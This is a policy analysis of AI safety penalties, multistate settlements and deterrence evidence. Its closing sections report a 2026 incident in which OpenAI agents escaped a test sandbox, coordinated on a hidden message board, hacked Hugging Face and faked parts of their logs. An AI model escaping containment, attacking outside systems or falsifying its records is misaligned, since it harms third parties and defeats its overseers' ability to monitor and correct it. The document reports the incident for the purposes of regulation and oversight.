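Shapira and Zingales estimated that using PFOA would bring DuPont about $1.1 billion in profit and that the incinerator would cost $18.8 million to build and run (all figures in 1984 dollars). Without the incinerator, they estimated that the pollution would cause at least $369 million in harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest the plant. The incinerator was therefore clearly worth its cost to society.

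Spending the $19 million was not clearly worthwhile for DuPont. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements and penalties, but $670 million of that came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, all those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million loss makes financial sense only if the chance of the loss is above 19%. If DuPont had expected to pay the same sums immediately, a 2% chance would have been enough.

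Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont would have put the chance as high as 19%. The payments resulted from four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' case. Company emails turned out to be searchable. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then used settlement money to pay for a health study of 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to disease. Even if each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

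The calculation uses hindsight, and nobody knows whether the executives made one like it. The internal documents show uncertainty about how harmful PFOA was, and no clear decision to hurt anyone. They also show that executives avoided finding out. In 1991 the executives turned down a request for more research and decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company that should have behaved well according to conventional theory, so the case shows how deterrence can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

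Government penalties made up less than 2% of what DuPont paid. West Virginia fined it $200,000 in 1997, and the US Environmental Protection Agency settled for $16.5 million in 2005 over information the company had failed to disclose. Almost all the rest came from private lawsuits, which depended on people having been hurt.

Delay would weaken an AI penalty in the same way. Suppose the state collects its $800 million ten years after the developer skips the tests, and the developer discounts future payments at 10% a year. The penalty is then worth about $308 million when the developer decides whether to skip the tests. If the developer has a 25% chance of paying it, the expected cost is $77 million, below the $200 million saving. To restore the deterrent, the state would need a penalty of about $2.1 billion, or a rule that adds interest from the date of the breach. Shapira and Zingales recommend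 redesigning the rules on such interest.

### When fines changed companies' behavior

DuPont faced weak and distant enforcement. Fines seem to have worked well on American pulp and paper mills, which faced more immediate enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tracked 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996, using the monthly reports each mill had to file on two common water pollutants. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds.

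Most of this effect came from mills in the state that had not been fined. They improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they now took the threat of a fine more seriously. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

The mills reported their own pollution, so a fine might have led them to misreport it instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether compliance after fines differed when an inspector was present, and found no sign that it did. Initially, only a little over 2% of plants were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds cut removed few violations. A frontier developer would be harder to monitor because it doesn't send the state monthly figures showing whether it kept its promises.

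Shimshack and Ward measured how a fine affected other plants under the same regulator, which limits what their result implies for states that plan to rely on one another. Developers would learn from a New York fine that New York's attorney general is willing to sue, but they would learn much less about an attorney general in another state who has never brought a case.

Raising the maximum penalty can also reduce violations. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) compared violations before and after the US government raised the maximum penalties for mishandling hazardous waste. According to Shimshack and Ward, violations fell after the change. This is the closest parallel to a legislature raising the cap in an AI law. But Stafford had no data on the penalties regulators imposed, and comparing two periods can't fully separate the effect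 of the new maximum from the effects of other changes.

A higher maximum penalty may matter less if states don't use it. *Enforcement Principles and Environmental Agencies* (2024) examined 6,048 hazardous-waste penalties in 32 states over 14 years and found that state penalties were typically much lower than federal ones. A legislature that lowers its penalty because other states have high caps could be relying on fines those states will never seek.

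### Does the size of the fine matter?

Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reports that American workplaces became safer after inspectors penalized them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz argues that the penalty drew busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked, and that they fixed those hazards to avoid the cost of an accident, which was far greater than the fine.

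A small penalty could work the same way when an AI developer forgets to file a document or misses a reporting deadline. It is much less likely to work when the developer deliberately skips tests to save $200 million, because its managers already know about the problem. All the safety penalties Scholz studied were also fairly small, so we can't infer from them what a penalty a thousand times larger would have done.

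Laboratory experiments, reviewed in *Complying with Environmental Regulations* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2020), clearly show that the size of the penalty affects compliance. In one experiment, participants chose 30 times whether to pay a guaranteed cost to comply or to risk an inspection and a penalty. They complied more often when either the penalty or the chance of inspection rose, and a larger penalty had more effect than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection. *Certainty of Punishment* points out that studies of real offending tend to find the reverse. One possible reason is that participants in the experiments are told the odds, whereas real offenders have to guess them and may assume they won't be caught.

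*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and punishments for corporate offenses, from price-fixing to pollution. Of its 25 average effects, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant and none was large. Punishment alone had no consistent effect, but punishment combined with other measures, such as inspections, had a small but significant one.

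Two years later, much the same team narrowed the evidence to 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They again found that a mix of measures deterred both companies and individuals most consistently. They recommend regular inspections, some cooperation with the industry and a range of other interventions.

These reviews do not show that fines fail. For companies, Simpson and colleagues estimated the correlation between punishment and compliance at 0.08, with a likely range from slightly below zero to 0.18. The estimate for combined measures was 0.11, which is within that range, so the data can't establish that combinations work better than punishment alone. Most of the averages drew on fewer than ten studies, and the more rigorous studies tended to find less deterrence. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) later used the same data in *Using meta-analysis under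 conditions of definitional ambiguity* to warn against pooling studies of a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime.

Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, reached a more positive conclusion from a survey limited mainly to pollution, workplace safety and taxes. They found that inspections and penalties deter violations substantially, although these don't explain everything companies do. Regulators in those fields measure compliance routinely, so researchers are more likely to detect an effect. This evidence deserves more weight than an average across very different offenses. It supports fines in general, but most of it concerns ordinary violations that save companies modest amounts.

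### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

Technology companies have received much larger fines, but it is hard to tell what those fines achieved. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. That was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

Investors seemed untroubled by the settlement. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on July 12, when news broke that the commission had approved it, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. Critics took this as proof that the penalty was too small.

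The rise in Facebook's share price in July doesn't prove that the company treated the fine as a cost of doing business. Share prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors already expected, and Facebook had announced in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. By July, investors may have been relieved that the settlement contained nothing worse. A fine can be a real loss to shareholders even if the shares rise on the day the amount becomes certain. The shares had also risen almost 6% on the day after the April announcement, but Facebook had published strong sales figures at the same time.

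We also can't tell from the share price whether breaking the order was profitable. If Facebook had expected a 25% chance of a $5 billion fine, the expected cost would have been $1.25 billion. Whether that was enough to make the violation unprofitable depends on how much Facebook earned from it, and there is no reliable public estimate of that.

Facebook's later conduct doesn't clearly show whether the fine changed its behavior. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to comply fully with the new order, misled parents about whom their children could talk to in a messaging app, and given app developers data it had promised to withhold. Meta disputed the accusations. Much of the alleged conduct took place before the 2019 settlement or within about a year of it, so it is weak evidence of how the company behaved once the fine and the order had taken effect.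 We also cannot observe what Facebook would have done without the fine.

The settlement also included a new order, which may have mattered more than the $5 billion penalty. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of new products, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify compliance. A false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. But the settlement did not fine Zuckerberg himself, and Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against it, objected that it protected executives and left the company's business model intact.

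### Three problems and their remedies

The most obvious problem with today's caps is that they are small relative to developers' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each have annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes and $3 million, the maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois, about every half hour. Even if all fifty states each collected that maximum, the total would be little more than a day's revenue. An $800 million penalty would be about six days' revenue, which the company would notice but could easily survive.

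Deterrence depends on how much a company saves by breaking the law, rather than on its revenue. An expected penalty of $250,000, a quarter of the $1 million cap, is enough to make a developer publish a document on time if doing so costs $50,000, but not enough to make it run tests that cost $200 million. The current caps may therefore work reasonably well for paperwork but badly for the safety measures that the paperwork describes.

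If companies expect their violations to go unnoticed, the state has to detect more of them. DuPont controlled almost all the information about its chemical, and Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties would have given it even more reason to hide what it knew. They propose letting insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, an arrangement known as *qui tam*. An AI developer's employees are likewise the people most likely to know that it skipped a test. Early enforcement would also help if developers respond to one another's fines as the paper mills did.

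A fine may also fail to punish the people who made the decision. By the time DuPont's pollution became news, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the coverage. Most of the directors in 1984 had belonged to a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings, so they had gained from the profits long before shareholders paid for the harm, and a larger corporate fine would not have changed that.

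Taking back the bonus is an obvious remedy, but a low chance of detection weakens it too. Suppose a manager earns an extra $5 million for releasing a model early, and the company takes it back only if the state proves that the manager skipped the tests. If the chance of that is 25%, the manager still expects to keep $3.75 million on average. The company would need to withhold the bonus until someone confirmed that the tests were done, or add a more serious consequence such as dismissal. Cason and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers whose workers could cause accidents did better when they tied pay to the outcome than when they paid a fixed wage and relied on goodwill.

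Court orders can change conduct that fines don't. If an order forbids a developer to release a model until it has run the tests, the developer saves nothing by skipping them. But orders also need enforcement. Facebook broke its 2012 order, and the paper mills did not respond detectably to formal orders that came without a fine. The Facebook case suggests one advantage of combining orders with fines, since Facebook's breach of the earlier order allowed the FTC to seek such a large penalty.

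Damage to a company's reputation could in principle cost more than any of these fines. Shapira and Zingales argue that the threat of such damage deters companies well when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but poorly when harm is delayed, widely spread and only probable. The harm from a skipped safety test fits the second description, because customers may see nothing wrong with the model. National newspapers covered the DuPont story only after lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. A state's case against a developer might also produce such documents, so even a case worth $1 million could matter if it made the evidence public. Most of that benefit would be lost if the state settled without releasing the evidence.

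### What this means for a discounted penalty

A state that discounts its penalty because it expects other states to add theirs has to consider how developers will behave in the meantime. Suppose it chooses $80 million, expecting nine other states to do the same. Until they do, a developer can still profit from skipping the tests, and it may learn to treat $80 million as the price of skipping them. At the day-care centers, lateness stayed high even after the fine ended, which suggests that people who come to see a penalty as a price don't quickly stop seeing it that way.

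That evidence is too limited to show that a low penalty would make developers less careful than no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini never raised their fine, so their study can't show whether a higher one would have made parents punctual again. A developer that skipped its tests when the total penalty was $80 million would probably reconsider if the total reached $800 million. The more certain problem is the harm it could cause before the total rises, because developers release new models often.

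A low cap also weakens a state's position with companies that would otherwise cooperate. Scholz argues that regulators get the best results by being lenient toward companies that act in good faith and severe toward those that don't, and that their bargaining power depends on the largest penalty they can credibly threaten. A state could therefore set a high maximum for deliberate breaches and impose small fines for late documents. If it instead lowers the maximum because other states may add penalties, it gives up the larger threat even when no other state acts.

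Better enforcement can make up for some of the discount, but not once the penalty falls below the $200 million that the developer saves. The $145 million penalty assumes that nine other states each have an even chance of acting. If none of them did, the remaining state could not make up the shortfall by hiring better investigators.

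## How multistate settlements set the total

Since the late 1970s, state attorneys general have pooled their cases against national companies and resolved them together in multistate settlements. By 2021 they were reaching 25 to 35 of these consumer-protection settlements a year, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. A legislature might conclude from this that it can safely rely on other states to add to its penalty.

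### From one investigation to one agreement

A multistate case usually starts when one or a few attorneys general investigate a company, then propose a working group and offer to lead it (Dishman 2020, *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*). The leaders often form an executive committee, which organizes document review and negotiates with the company. Lawyers from other states join regular calls and share evidence, and some states also share staff and costs. If the states sue under their own laws, they file nearly identical complaints in their own courts, but the company still negotiates with them as a group.

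The committee and the company agree on a sum of money and on any changes the company must make. The leaders then send the terms to other attorneys general, who each decide whether to sign. A state that signs gives up its claims and receives a share of the money under an agreed formula, even if it took no part in the case. A state that refuses gets nothing from the agreement but can still sue.

Joining a multistate case lets a small office pursue a company it couldn't afford to fight alone. Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called these cases a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources, according to *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates*, a law firm's account of a 2022 panel. The company also benefits because it can settle once. Dishman notes that companies often want all or most states included, because any state left out could sue later over the same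 conduct.

The leading states do most of the work, but they also control the negotiations. Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* describes another panel, where speakers worried that executive committees sometimes divide the money unfairly to the other states' disadvantage.

### Why the total differs from the sum of the penalties

Each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a trial, so the total rarely matches the maximum penalties in the statutes. Suppose ten states each have an $80 million penalty, or $800 million in total. Suppose also that the 25% chance of a penalty in the example combines a 50% chance that the states discover the skipped tests with a 50% chance that they then win.

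Once the states have discovered the lapse, the developer expects to lose $400 million if all ten cases go to trial. It would also spend $20 million defending each case, so it would pay up to $600 million to settle. If a trial would cost each state another $10 million, the ten states together would accept anything above $300 million. The settlement could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on how well each side bargains.

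The developer can anticipate this when deciding whether to run the tests. With a 50% chance of discovery, a $400 million settlement has an expected cost of $200 million, which is what the developer saves by skipping the tests. A $300 million settlement has an expected cost of $150 million, so skipping them becomes profitable. Ten penalties that would be just large enough to deter the developer at trial can therefore fail to deter it if the states settle for less.

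Settlements can also include money for consumers and changes to a company's practices. In 2017, hackers obtained data on nearly 150 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax, which later settled with fifty attorneys general. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that Equifax agreed to a $425 million fund for consumers and paid the states $175 million, an average of $3.5 million each. Equifax also had to reorganize its data security team and improve its monitoring. An attorney general may reasonably accept less money in return for changes like these.

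Low penalty caps limit what states can demand, because a company can admit the violation and pay the maximum. If California, New York and Illinois could each collect only $1 million for a skipped test, they could not use those penalties to bargain for $400 million. They would need some other threat, such as a court order, embarrassing evidence or claims under other laws.

### The tobacco settlement

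The largest multistate settlement ended the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies over the cost of treating illnesses caused by smoking. In 1997 the states and the companies proposed a national agreement worth about $368.5 billion over 25 years, but it needed an act of Congress and never became law, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota each settled separately.

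In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with the four largest tobacco companies. The payments continue indefinitely, and the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* gives an estimate of $206 billion for the first 25 years. The proposed national agreement had a larger total, but it would have covered all fifty states and also paid for claims by individual smokers.

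In January 1999 Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told state legislators that encouraging every state to sign had been "the big fight in the negotiation", according to a North Dakota Legislature record. The negotiators gave each state a fixed percentage of the money. If a state didn't sign, the total payment fell by that state's percentage, so the companies didn't pay for a state that could still sue them. A state with a 2% share would have given up its money by refusing, but the other states would still have received the same amounts.

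The agreement also reduced most of the payments by about 12% in the early years to account for the four states that had already settled. An independent agent held most of the money until June 30, 2000, or until courts had given final approval in at least 80% of the signing states and those states held at least 80% of the shares, whichever came first. This meant that a few states with slow courts couldn't delay payment to the others.

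Some states received money although their legal claims were doubtful. In 1997 TIME's *State Settlements Create Smoke Screen* reported that most of the states suing had no law making cigarette companies liable for Medicaid bills, the public cost of treating people on low incomes. A few of the states that signed in 1998 had not sued, but the companies paid them because they wanted to end the threat of lawsuits nationwide. Dishman objects that weak claims can benefit from strong ones, and that courts rarely examine the weak ones because the cases settle.

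The $206 billion is a poor guide to the penalties a company might face for breaking a law. The parties agreed that none of it settled any liability for a fine or penalty. Companies generally can't deduct fines from their taxable income, which gives them a reason to want that wording. The annual payments also depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they are more like a tax on future sales than a punishment for past conduct. Under the terms that Minnesota won and Texas later matched, the cost was about 64 cents a pack, and companies could pass at least part of that on to smokers.

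Higher prices were one of the settlement's aims, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The agreement also banned marketing aimed at children, including cartoons in cigarette advertising. The association reports that US cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6% in 2019. Cigarette taxes, smoking bans, and other policies also contributed to these declines.

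### Paying more when more governments sign

The opioid settlements gave governments a stronger reason to persuade one another to join. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, offered up to $26 billion to settle claims about their part in the opioid epidemic. States and thousands of cities and counties had sued, and any of them could have continued alone. The companies therefore offered a participating state more if its cities and counties also gave up their claims, or if it passed a law barring those claims.

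A developer could use the same method to bring in other states. Suppose it offers each of ten states $30 million, but raises this to $50 million if all ten sign. If one state refused, the other nine would together lose $180 million, so they would press it to join. Under the tobacco agreement, by contrast, one state's refusal didn't reduce the others' shares.

Because of this bonus, the last state to sign might demand some of the $180 million that its signature is worth to the others. Fixing each state's share in advance makes such a demand easier to refuse, because any change would mean renegotiating the shares of all ten states.

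### Protecting the states that sign early

A state that settles early risks missing a better offer later. It can reduce that risk with a most-favored-state clause, which entitles it to any better terms that another state wins. The *Texas Fee Payment Agreement* (1998) describes such a clause in Texas's tobacco settlement of January 1998. If the companies settled with another state on better terms before a verdict, Texas would receive comparable terms, adjusted for differences such as population. Minnesota settled in May, and by late July Texas and the companies had amended their agreement, so Texas gained from Minnesota's tougher fight without going to trial itself.

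The 46-state agreement had a narrower clause that let the signing states claim, until October 2000, better terms obtained by another state or local government. They could not claim better financial terms if that government had already begun its trial or won a judgment. Minnesota had settled late in its trial, so a later deal like Minnesota's would not have increased payments to the 46 states.

A clause that gives early signers any better terms offered later makes states more willing to settle early, but it also makes raising an offer more expensive for the developer. Suppose nine states have each settled for $40 million and a tenth demands $60 million. Without the clause, accepting that demand costs the developer an extra $20 million. With it, the developer has to pay all ten states an extra $20 million, or $200 million in total, so it may prefer to fight the tenth state in court. Knowing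 this, the tenth state may accept $40 million, which would keep the total down.

### Joining or going alone

Some states have won much more by staying out of multistate settlements. In November 2022, 40 states settled with Google for $391.5 million over claims that it had misled people about tracking their location. Texas pursued its own lawsuits and settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, three and a half times what the 40 states received together and about 140 times their average share.

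| Who settled with Google | Claims | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, October 2022 | Location tracking | $85 million |
| 40 states, November 2022 | Location tracking | $391.5 million, an average of $9.8 million each |
| Texas, May 2025 | Location tracking, private browsing, and face and voice data | $1.375 billion |

Besides location tracking, the Texas agreement covered claims that Google had misled people about its private browsing mode and collected face and voice data without consent. A Texas law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation involving biometric data, and most states have nothing similar. Texas had used that law to obtain $1.4 billion from Meta in July 2024 over facial recognition. Its large settlement with Google may therefore owe more to the biometric law than to acting alone.

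Arizona is a closer comparison, because its $85 million came only from claims about location tracking. It settled a month before the 40 states did and received almost nine times their average share. But states are more likely to act alone when they have strong cases, so an average state shouldn't expect to do as well. A state that acts alone also pays for its own lawyers and can lose.

A separate settlement can also look worse than the group's offer. In 1997 TIME contrasted Florida's $11.3 billion tobacco settlement with the $18 billion the state would have received under the proposed national agreement. But that agreement never took effect, so Florida could not have relied on it.

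The case against Deutsche Bank also suggests that a state gains from strong powers of its own. The bank helped manipulate LIBOR, an interest rate used in financial contracts around the world. Dishman reports that it paid about $2.5 billion to American and British authorities in 2015, including $600 million to New York's financial regulator. Two years later, 45 state attorneys general together obtained $220 million. This added only about 9% to the bank's earlier payments, and New York's regulator alone had collected almost three times as much as the 45 attorneys general.

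These cases give legislatures a reason to set a high maximum AI penalty. Suppose a ten-state group offers each member $40 million. A state with an $80 million penalty and a 50% chance of winning would expect the same amount from suing alone, before trial costs, so it has little reason to leave the group. With an $800 million penalty, it would expect $400 million and could demand a larger share or sue alone. A state that sets a low penalty because it expects others to act therefore has less bargaining power even when they do.

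If all ten states had maximum penalties of $800 million, they could threaten the developer with expected losses of $4 billion once they had discovered the lapse. The total would again be excessive. The states could negotiate jointly and settle for a smaller sum without any of them having lowered its maximum in advance, but they wouldn't have to settle for less, and any state could still break away to seek more.

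### Who leads, who signs and how long it takes

States differ greatly in how much they enforce their consumer-protection laws. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) examined 798 cases about unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) that state and federal agencies resolved in 2014. Nine states, which the study calls "Heavies", brought many cases, often against larger companies, and dominated the leadership of joint cases. Nine others made little or no use of their laws.

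Most state cases were also small. The median case recovered only $19,356, because many cases targeted individuals or tiny businesses. A state can therefore enforce its laws actively without any experience of the long, expensive case it would need to bring against a frontier developer.

Large states did not always do the most. Colorado, Iowa and Vermont were among the nine leaders, while California's attorney general resolved only two cases that year, though one recovered $28.4 million. It is hard to judge an office by a single year because it may spend several years on one large case.

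Dishman cites a longer-term count by the political scientist Paul Nolette, who found that New York led multistate cases twice as often as the next most active state. California and Illinois were also among the ten most frequent leaders. The three states with frontier AI laws therefore have more experience than most states in organizing joint cases, which should help if other states pass similar laws.

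Dishman warns that states may join a case for the money even when federal agencies have already punished the company, and that this free-riding may discourage the states that lead these cases from starting difficult ones. That would matter more for frontier AI, because finding out that a developer skipped a test takes technical investigation before there is any money to share.

Political divisions could also make cooperation harder. The 2022 panel discussed growing partisanship, declining collegiality and some states' departure from the national association. Yet fifty attorneys general signed the Equifax settlement, so states can still cooperate across party lines when many of their own residents are victims. They may not cooperate as easily over a safety violation that has not yet hurt anyone.

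Multistate cases are also slow. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, four years before the 46-state settlement. Attorneys general began investigating Google's location tracking after a 2018 news report and settled in 2022. The 45 states in the LIBOR case settled six years after the manipulation ended.

As in DuPont's case, delay weakens deterrence. At the same 10% discount rate, a four-year wait would cut the expected cost of an $800 million penalty from $200 million to $137 million. The developer could also release several more untested models before the states reached a settlement.

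### What carries over to frontier AI

States have acted together on a large scale in past multistate cases, but in most of them the harm was already visible and each state had a law it could use. Cox and colleagues note that every state had a consumer-protection act by 1981. By contrast, only California, New York and Illinois have enacted the frontier safety duties, and an attorney general elsewhere can't sue a developer for breaking another state's law.

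Other states could still sue under their consumer-protection laws if a developer lied about its testing, much as states have brought coordinated suits against OpenAI over its safety claims. They would have a much weaker case if the developer skipped a test but never misled their residents about it. A state considering a lower penalty should therefore estimate separately how likely other states are to take part in cases over false statements and in cases over failures to follow a framework.

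The tobacco companies paid states with doubtful claims only because they faced enormous potential losses in other states. Three states with penalties of $1 million for a first violation can't create similar pressure. A developer could pay all three and still have little reason to settle with the other 47.

The states would also have trouble finding out about a skipped test. People already knew that smoking caused disease, and Equifax announced its own data breach, but a developer may be the only one that knows it skipped a test until something goes wrong. If skipping the test led to a catastrophe, many states would probably sue under their general laws, whether or not they had a frontier AI act. In the example, though, the catastrophe does $60 billion of damage and the developer has only $15 billion, so the states would be suing after the harm was done and could not recover enough to cover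 it.

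## Whether other states are acting on frontier AI, and what could stop them

A state that lowers its penalty because it expects others to add theirs is relying on those states to pass similar laws, investigate the same failure and collect penalties for it. By December 2026, three states had frontier AI laws, and sixteen had demanded answers or sued over one serious safety failure at OpenAI. None of these states appeared to have collected a frontier safety penalty. Congress was also considering bills that could cancel the state laws.

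### The spread of state laws

California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws within ten months of one another. Lawmakers in other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have introduced similar bills, but no fourth state had enacted one by December 2026.

More states may follow, partly because OpenAI now wants them to. The company did not support SB 53 until after Governor Newsom had signed it, but it has since backed the New York and Illinois laws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules while Congress debates, and those rules eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, replied that this seemed to him like normal federalism.

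OpenAI's support makes it easier for a fourth state to copy the existing laws, which cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. That support is weak evidence of whether nine other states would adopt penalties of $80 million, which developers would have much more reason to oppose. A legislature that discounts its own penalty because other states may add theirs needs to predict how large those penalties will be, as well as how many states will have one.

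New York took much of the text of its frontier AI law from California's, and Illinois followed closely, so conduct that falls outside one law may well fall outside all three. In July 2026, a major incident turned out to fall outside California's law.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no route to the open internet. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, apparently to find information about the test. According to the news site Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message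 board and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, although California's SB 53 did not require it to. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody reported any deaths or injuries. It also covers some dangerously deceptive behavior by models, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But it exempts behavior during safety evaluations, and that exemption covered OpenAI's test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

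A higher cap would have made no difference here, because a developer can't owe a penalty for failing to file a report that the law doesn't require. Other states therefore can't rely on California's penalties to deter this kind of failure.

California could still penalize OpenAI under SB 53 if the tests broke a promise in the company's published framework, since that duty applies whether or not anyone is hurt. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses leading AI companies, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels.

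Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Calvin thought that bill's mandatory audits could have helped prevent it. OpenAI did let METR and another research group investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which could give at least one state better evidence than OpenAI allowed those groups to collect.

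### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and The Next Web cited doubts that it could make the changes in time.

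The request would widen the law, which isn't the same as raising its penalties. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the safeguards are that expensive, a $1 million penalty would not deter a company inclined to leave them out. The remark also supports the running example's assumption that a developer can save a great deal by skipping a safety measure.

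Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them as easily, though he added that the rules might still be necessary. This competitive effect gives OpenAI a reason to want the same duties in every state, so its support for other states copying them could last even if public attention to the incident fades.

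### States that investigated

State attorneys general were already looking into OpenAI before the incident. In June, a coalition of them asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. Their letter cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office lists the states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*: Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina,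 Texas and Utah.

None of the three states with a frontier AI law signed, so the states that acted together had no frontier safety penalty to impose. California opened its own investigation.

Alabama went further than the other signatories. On August 24, its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state also issued a subpoena to find out whether weak safeguards had violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws. In mid-September, OpenAI still hadn't handed over everything the state wanted, according to Knowles's *Katherine Robertson* (2026).

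California reported similar trouble. In its later lawsuit, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with a small amount of mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If California's account is accurate, even a state with a large attorney general's office and a developer based within its borders can struggle to get evidence. The 25% chance of success in the running example could then be too high for smaller states.

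It could also be too high because of how these states learned of the incident. Another company noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI then published its own account. If a developer skipped a test and no visible attack followed, attorneys general would have no known incident to write a letter about.

### States that sued

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint accuses the company and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's dangers and marketing it to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida wants damages, a court order, the company's profits from the alleged conduct and up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). At that rate, the state would need 80,000 violations to reach $800 million,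 slightly more than the 75,000 that the New Mexico jury found against Meta.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. They allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI tells the public that the chatbot is safe. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

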